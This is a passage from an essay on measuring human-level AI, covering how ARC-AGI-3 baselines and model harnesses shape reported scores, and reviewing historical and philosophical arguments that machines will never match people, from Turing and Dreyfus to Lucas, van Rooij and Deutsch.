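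An average member of the public would score well below 100%, because the baseline for a level ignores everyone who failed to complete it. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, which is true in the sense that somebody solved each one. But the results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder still.

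The online commenter momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning the foundation chose its method to get the result it wanted. That seems too harsh, since the foundation explains its method openly and published the data from the public games. But momom2 is right that 100% is not a typical person's score.

In April 2026 the foundation also changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, partly because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that good reasoning alone couldn't match. Scores rose by only about half a point, but human level became slightly easier to reach without any change in the people or the games.

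### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software around the model.

With the standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after every move. It starts the next move with the information it needs to play and any notes it wrote. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the private reasoning between moves and compress the older parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

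| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the last row. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best on the standard harness. On games it solved both ways, it was more than three times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

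OpenAI had already seen this with the previous model, Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was puzzled that Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. Besides discarding Sol's reasoning, the official harness dropped the earliest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost what it had learned at the start. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

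In the summary on its launch page, OpenAI gave only Astra's 99.9%. Many reports, including TNW's, compared that with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out that the two numbers came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for about two months.

### Is memory a tool?

Astra's notes were less of an unfair advantage than they seem. The people in San Francisco had no scratch pad, but they could remember their plans from one move to the next, while Astra forgot its plans after each move and got back only a page of notes. Turing described a human computer who leaves a note before each break and loses nothing, because the note contains everything needed for the next step. Astra had to select what to write down, and it seems to have lost a great deal.

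OpenAI therefore has a good case that the adapter only gives Astra what every human player had, a continuous train of thought. If so, the 99.9% score better reflects a comparison in which neither side has tools. ARC Prize also has a good case for the standard harness, because it is the same for every company's model and everything a model carries forward is visible. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, which are stricter than any it set for people.

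At first the foundation did not want harness scores on its official leaderboard, because it thought an AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". Its early tests supported this view. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game.

Since then, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have reported near-perfect scores on the public games without changing the models, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. But anyone can study the public games before building a harness, and the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. Such scores partly measure the ingenuity of whoever built the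 harness. This objection is much weaker for the adapter, because its features are meant for any long task. The foundation now reports scores for both the standard harness and the adapter.

It also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, and Astra used this to build its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize warns that results like these should be credited to the model and its tools together, since the people had no way to run code.

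Like the human level, the machine's score, m(t), is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the tools. If "people" means the foundation's baseline, the claim "Astra matches people at ARC-AGI-3" is true with the adapter but false with the standard harness.

### Astra against three human levels

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to measuring h0, the unaided human level, because the human players had only the game in front of them. At maximum reasoning effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. With the standard harness, Astra did worse than the baseline, though it may have done better than the average player.

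The result changes if people have current tools. Anyone with access to Astra and the adapter could copy its moves and score 99.9%, so Astra can't surpass people who use it well. People could add at most 0.1 percentage points, which makes them redundant at these games.

Nobody has measured a fixed-date level. Measuring one would be easy, because the games take minutes and don't depend on a skill that people have stopped practising. Players could have paper, a laptop and the programming languages of 2010. Paper would help them keep track of what they had tried, and a programmer could search for the shortest solution, as Astra did in PRO-LONG. Players would still have to use moves to discover the rules. Astra would probably stay ahead, but by a smaller margin.

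The results are quite different for paid work. Epoch AI tested Astra on the organisation's own research tasks and would not have accepted any of the output without changes.

| Human level | Puzzle games | Epoch AI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Astra ahead with the adapter, behind the baseline without it | Astra far ahead, since people could hardly begin without a computer |
| Tools of 2010 | Astra probably ahead | Unclear |
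| Current tools | A tie, if people use Astra well | People ahead |

Huang's statement is easiest to defend using the first row of the table and hardest using the bottom right-hand cell. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has been using Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it works faster. Goertzel also complains that the model lacks a creative spark.

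Definitions that require machines to be cheaper than people raise another difficulty. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Even if people finished only a third of the games, they would cost far less per solution. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity to power a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but wages are the better comparison because they are what it costs to hire a person.

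### Marcus's reply and the results since

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, replied on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and was especially pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, which he has long said AI would need. In one game, for example, Astra invented a compact notation for the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them.

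But Marcus denied that success at ARC-AGI-3 proves a system is AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He proposed testing Astra on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. According to the AGI Society, the two had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus at least has a checkable threshold.

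The foundation agrees with Marcus about its test. It says it explained at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and after Astra's result it repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation announced this view before any machine had succeeded, so this isn't the AI effect in its usual form. It had treated solving the games as a requirement for AGI, which allows for other requirements.

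Newer models have since done better. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users had complained about the model's flaws. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives results for both harnesses.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
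| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20 points with one harness and by less than three with the other. No model yet meets the foundation's requirement that an AGI should solve the games with the standard harness.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. In its paper, the foundation calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", because each new version tests whatever machines still can't do. The series could still end if the designers ran out of things that people can learn and machines can't. But that depends on keeping the rule that ordinary people can solve every task. Most people rarely invent a genuinely new idea, so a test of invention could easily raise the human standard from that of an ordinary person to that of an exceptional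 scientist.

### Should researchers keep the target?

Some people would rather drop the term "AGI", given how little agreement there was about what had arrived. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should pursue a variety of more specific goals. The September announcements support this argument, since "62.7% with the standard harness" is far more informative than "AGI has arrived".

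The 2026 proposal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" would replace AGI as the goal with a machine that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't. Its supporters argue that people are specialists, so matching a human wouldn't make a machine general. That may be right, but the new goal still compares machines with people, so it still has to specify what tools the people have. Emphasizing learning doesn't avoid this problem. ARC-AGI-3 tries to measure learning, and the result depended on both the human baseline and the harness.

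An older post on the forum LessWrong goes further and argues that progress comes from better tools rather than cleverer minds, which would make building a cleverer mind the wrong aim. The history of calculation partly supports this, because human computers gained far more from tables and machines than from any improvement in their brains. But somebody had to invent them. When Astra was given a way to run code, it wrote its own route-finders and patrol-predictors within a single game. A machine that can do this reliably is a source of new tools, so the post's argument is no reason to stop trying to build one.

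The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended AGI as a target in June 2026. He argued that a destination can be clear from far away and vague close up without being incoherent. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London, for example, knows which way to go and can tell whether they are getting closer. Near the end, it becomes debatable whether arriving means reaching the first suburb, the ring road or Trafalgar Square, but London is still a real destination.

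The disagreements after Astra's release look much like this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Brockman thinks it arrived around the time of Astra. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks it hasn't arrived, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. All three can agree that Astra is much closer to AGI than Deep Blue was.

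Irving's argument works only if the target stays in place. The current aided level rises as fast as the machine approaches it, because every improvement in the machine also improves people's tools. The unaided level and a fixed-date level stay roughly in place, so a definition that uses either one can have vague edges and still give researchers something to aim for.

A vague definition of AGI is a more serious problem when something depends on the exact date it arrives. When OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to reaching AGI, the two companies had a reason to care whether a particular model counted. By September 2026 the agreement no longer depended on reaching AGI, and Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without having to prove that it had begun.

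## Claims that a machine will never do something

People have often claimed that machines will never do some particular thing. One reply is that machines took over calculation, which people had once treated as a sign of genius. This reply works better against some claims than others, depending on the reason for saying "never".

| Reason for saying "never" | Example | What would refute the claim |
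|---|---|---|
| Experience of past machines | No machine will use words properly | A machine that does |
| An argument from principle | Gödel's theorem prevents any machine from matching a mind | A mistake in the argument, or a machine that matches a mind |
| A limit on people and machines alike | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | A mistake in the proof |
| A definition | No machine can surpass people who are free to use it | Nothing, unless people change the definition |

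### Generalising from past machines

Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly and do something really new. People seldom gave reasons for these claims. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had noticed came from a lack of memory, since machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare until shortly before 1950.

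Machines have since done some of the things on Turing's list. Language models make mistakes, learn from experience, at least during training, and use words properly by most people's standards. Whether a machine can enjoy strawberries, or anything else, seems to depend on whether it is conscious, and Turing noticed that many of these claims were really about consciousness. Better performance would not settle whether a machine is conscious, so the use of calculators is irrelevant to that question.

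The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did give reasons. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that good chess players notice which part of the board matters and concentrate on it, rather than counting out every possible line of play. He doubted that anyone could program that kind of attention. Counting out every line looked hopeless too, because the number of lines multiplies with each extra move. Two years later an MIT program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus at chess. He protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said computers couldn't play chess, which seems fair.

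But Dreyfus's reasons did suggest that programs would not get much further without something like human intuition, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play, but it didn't follow that a machine had to play the same way. Similar reasoning would have ruled out mechanical calculators, because calculating prodigies relied on extraordinary memory, which gears don't have.

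### Mathematical discovery

Mathematical discovery seemed a safer example than chess of something a machine would never do. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a computer Charles Babbage had designed but never built, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark was reasonable given the evidence she had, but didn't rule out a machine that could think for itself. Others had turned her remark into the claim that machines can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what their teachers taught them.

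In 2026 AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the difficulty of certain calculations that had been open since the late 1970s.

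The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had discovered a proof "working with Claude", the company's AI model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

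The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to check that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a subtly different statement. Mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result.

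These proofs refute the claim that no machine will ever help to discover important mathematics. The Riemann proof came from a person with a tool, so it is arguably evidence about h(t), the current aided level, and not about what Claude can do alone. The same argument is much weaker for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which an AI research system found. The originality of the Riemann proof is also hard to judge. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", but mathematicians still have to work out what the ideas are.

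### Gödel's theorem

A valid proof that machines can't do something isn't weakened by the other things machines have done. But if an argument would also rule out something machines already do, such as the arithmetic calculators perform, it must contain a mistake.

The philosopher John Lucas based the best-known argument of this kind on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas reasons roughly as follows.

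1. Take a formal system S, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules. Suppose S is consistent, so that it never proves a contradiction, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in S".
3. If S proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So S doesn't prove G.
4. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.
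5. Any machine that proves theorems works like some formal system, so there is a true sentence G that it can't prove.
6. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
7. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the improved machine is a new system with a new unprovable sentence.

Turing had already replied to arguments like this, pointing out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds are machines, not which are better. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and called the questions they could not answer "niggling". So even if Lucas were right, a machine could beat people at anything an employer or a psychologist would think of testing, and count as AGI under most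 definitions.

The standard objection is to step 6. A person can see that *if S is consistent*, then G is true, but a machine that uses S can prove this as well. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people's mathematical reasoning also follows some very complicated formal system, they can't prove its consistency either, so they have no advantage over the machine.

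The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the article appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But having to assume that we are consistent doesn't make us so. Mathematicians depend on such assumptions in practice. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof are guaranteed not to accept a false one, but that guarantee relies on set theory.

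People also seem to have blind spots like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. Paul Benacerraf objected that the system behind human reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to write down, in which case nobody could construct its unprovable sentence. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen lists Putnam among several logicians who think that arguments of this kind fail.

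The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that consciousness must depend on quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. The objection about consistency applies to his version too. And if Penrose were right, only ordinary computers would fall short, since someone could presumably build a machine that used the same physics as the brain.

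### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accepted that the mind is a kind of computation but argued that machine learning could not reproduce it in any realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia only has to find a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and the search doesn't have to succeed every time.

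Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this is still intractable, meaning the time needed grows too fast as situations become more complicated. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about a thousand steps when n is 10 and about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. The puzzle supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either a small program can predict every answer, or no small program can do noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to find out which.
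2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved this puzzle intractable, given standard assumptions.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, the answers would be predictable, and otherwise they wouldn't be.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

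They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that behave quite differently from people under rigorous testing.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a mistake in step 3. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in the puzzle may follow patterns that have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is much more orderly than arbitrary patterns are; for instance, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess.

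Guerzhoy also checks the proof against a task that machines can already learn. Nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people, so it would apply equally well to pictures. It would then rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which machines can obviously learn to do because it only requires averaging some numbers.

Someone might defend the proof by noting that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for such procedures. If the training data include the intermediate steps they wrote down, the procedure may be easier to learn. How hard people are to imitate may therefore depend on whether the training data show how they used their tools.

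Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against this particular proof, though he doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible. Van Rooij and Guest still hold to their conclusion, arguing in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no existing AI system can realistically have people's general abilities, because each took years at most to create.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds a broader reason to doubt such claims. If people are physical and evolved by a physical process, then nature has produced human-level language at least once. If producing it were intractable, evolution would have had to be astronomically lucky. This supports the view that the problem is tractable in theory, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and it may have needed more computation than any company could afford.

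Other arguments from principle are correct but apply to only one design. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of previous words. Guerzhoy points out that such a model can't add whole numbers of every length, because it can't look back at all the relevant digits when the numbers are long enough. Critics who compare modern language models to n-gram models are in effect predicting that the modern models will have similar weaknesses. But GPT-5 got full marks for arithmetic with its tools turned off, so the comparison is misleading at least for arithmetic.

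### Limits on people and machines alike

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and would stop if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong about D in both cases.

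Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Calculators are no evidence against this claim, but it doesn't give people an advantage, because nobody has a method that works for every program either. For example, programmers know how to write a program that looks for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis and stops only if it finds one. Nobody knew whether it would stop until November 2026, when Alpöge's proof showed that it will run forever. Turing's theorem rules out only a single method for all such problems, so machines may still be able to solve them one at a time.

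Cryptography has a simpler example. A one-time pad is a secret random key as long as the message, which the sender uses once and throws away. Without the key, neither a person nor a machine can work out the message, no matter what tools they have.

One of the AI proofs of 2026 also established a limit. For a two-by-two grid of numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant even for large grids. But VP ≠ VNP implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent of a grid with n rows grows faster than any polynomial, such as n² or n¹⁰. A faster calculator would finish sooner but would still need as many steps.

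Other supposed limits are only conjectures. The intractability argument depends on an assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, roughly the idea that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Most experts believe this, but no one has proved it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. A refutation would mean that some problems are easier than researchers had assumed, though it would not show that P = NP.

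### Why a rising standard protects no ability

Some claims that a machine will never do something are true by definition. If people can always copy a machine's answers, no machine can surpass people who use it well. And if intelligence is defined as whatever machines haven't done yet, no machine will ever be intelligent. Turing noticed a similar problem with his critics, who were rarely impressed by a description of how a machine might do something they had said it couldn't. Any method a machine could use had to be mechanical, and they thought a mechanical method was "really rather base".

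Calculators don't refute these claims, since the claims would be true whatever machines could do. For the same reason, they are no help in predicting which abilities machines will acquire. It is easy to miss this because two different statements about the human level sound alike:

- For every year y, there is some later year t in which m(t) > h(y).
- There is some year t in which m(t) > h(t).

The first means that machines eventually exceed every past human level. The second means that at some point they exceed the human level at that time. The first can be true while the second is false, as in this invented example.

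| Year | Machine alone | People with current tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40 | 45 |
| 2010 | 50 | 55 |
| 2020 | 60 | 65 |
| 2030 | 70 | 75 |

People are always five points ahead of the machine of the same year. Yet the machine of 2010 scores 50, more than people scored in 2000, and the machine of 2020 scores more than people did in 2010. If the pattern continues, machines will pass every human score in the table but will always score lower than people in the same year.

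Suppose drafting a contract takes a score of 45. In 2000 only people can do it. By 2010 the machine can do it alone, and the people's five-point lead doesn't help those who draft contracts for a living. People are now ahead only on harder work, which takes a score of 51 to 55, and by 2020 the machine can do that too. So people with tools may always be ahead, but it doesn't follow that there is any particular task machines will never do.

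This doesn't mean that machines will do everything, either. The machine might stop improving at 62 and never pass the human level of 2020. Whether machines will pass every past human level depends on how good they get, which can't be settled by definition.

Even if machines eventually learn each task that people invent, there may never be a year by which they have learned all of them. Suppose people invent one new kind of task every year, and machines take three years to learn each one. In 2030, machines would still be learning the tasks from 2028, 2029 and 2030, and they would be equally far behind in every later year. If the list of tasks is fixed, machines will have learned all of them once they learn the last one, provided that they don't forget the earlier ones. A single AGI would also have to combine the abilities of all those machines.

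Lucas used this kind of reasoning to answer the charge that he was contradicting himself. He thought some machine could simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, but no single machine could simulate every piece. He compared this to the fact that every number has a greater one, but no number is greater than all the others. The comparison answers the charge, but it also means that his argument, even if sound, gives no example of mind-like behaviour that no machine could ever simulate.

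### How much the failed predictions show

Many people have wrongly claimed that a machine would never do something, but their mistakes don't show that all such claims are wrong. Unless someone finds a proof, events can refute such a claim but can't confirm it, because a machine might still succeed next year.

Suppose that in 1950 people made 100 such claims, of which 60 were false and 40 were true. Machines have since refuted 30 of the false ones. Every claim that events have settled was therefore wrong, even though 40 of the original 100 were true. The record would look the same if only those 30 had been false.

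The record is even less reliable because people retell the story of Dreyfus losing to a chess program, while hardly anyone writes about a claim that has held up for another year. Optimistic predictions about machines have failed too. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The failure of that prediction doesn't show that machines will never do this, but a fair count of bad predictions would include it.

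Calculation was also unusually easy to mechanise. De Prony had reduced it to simple rules long before machines were widely used. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for recognising a friend's face or walking over rough ground. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

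Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, so both feel effortless even though they require an enormous amount of processing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we find it difficult mostly because we are bad at it. If so, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and the fact that machines mastered arithmetic early is weak evidence about when they will master anything else. Moravec still expected machines to eventually master the abilities that are harder for them.

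Machine learning has since made it possible to build machines for some tasks without writing out the rules. Nobody could write down exact rules for recognising the objects in a photograph, but in 2012 a neural network learned to do it well from labelled examples. Guerzhoy uses this as his main example of a task that turned out to be learnable. The best evidence against "never" is therefore the variety of methods that have proved such claims wrong. Machines calculate by fixed rules, Deep Blue played chess by searching huge numbers of positions, and neural networks recognise pictures by learning from examples. Anyone defending a particular "never" now has to explain why neither these methods nor any new one will work.

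Still, these successes came in tasks whose results can usually be checked, such as doing sums, playing chess, labelling pictures and proving theorems. That makes it easier to train machines and to notice when they succeed. The successes are weaker evidence about tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is, such as raising a child or deciding what a town should build. Like the children in Turing's example who thought everyone spoke English, people who say machines can't do something because they never have are generalising from too few examples. People who say machines will do it because they always have in the end may be making the same mistake.

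### Deutsch's claim about people

The physicist David Deutsch makes nearly the opposite claim, that *people* could eventually understand anything that can be explained. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers". One computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks something similar is true of explanations. Our brains are slow and forgetful, but computers can make up for that, so in his view people with enough tools could understand anything that an alien or AI could. If he is right, a superintelligent machine could think faster than people but could not have ideas that they could never understand.

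However, carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. De Prony's workers produced logarithms without knowing what a logarithm was. A person with paper and unlimited time could work through every step of an AI model's calculations without understanding any of its conclusions. Deutsch can reply that he means creating and criticising explanations, not just following rules. But some explanations may be too long for anyone to learn in a lifetime. If a machine has to store such an explanation and work through it, it is unclear in what sense the person understands it. We could count the machine as part of the person, but that would make Deutsch's claim true for the same uninteresting reason that no machine can surpass people who are free to use it.

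The Riemann proof is a good test case. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At an hour a page and 2,000 hours a year, it would take 125 years to read. For now, people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. Deutsch would presumably expect mathematicians to find a shorter explanation that a person could learn, perhaps with the help of AI. They may well succeed, since the first proof of a theorem is often much longer than later ones. But Deutsch sets no deadline, so if they haven't found one in a hundred years, he could still say that they need more time or better tools.
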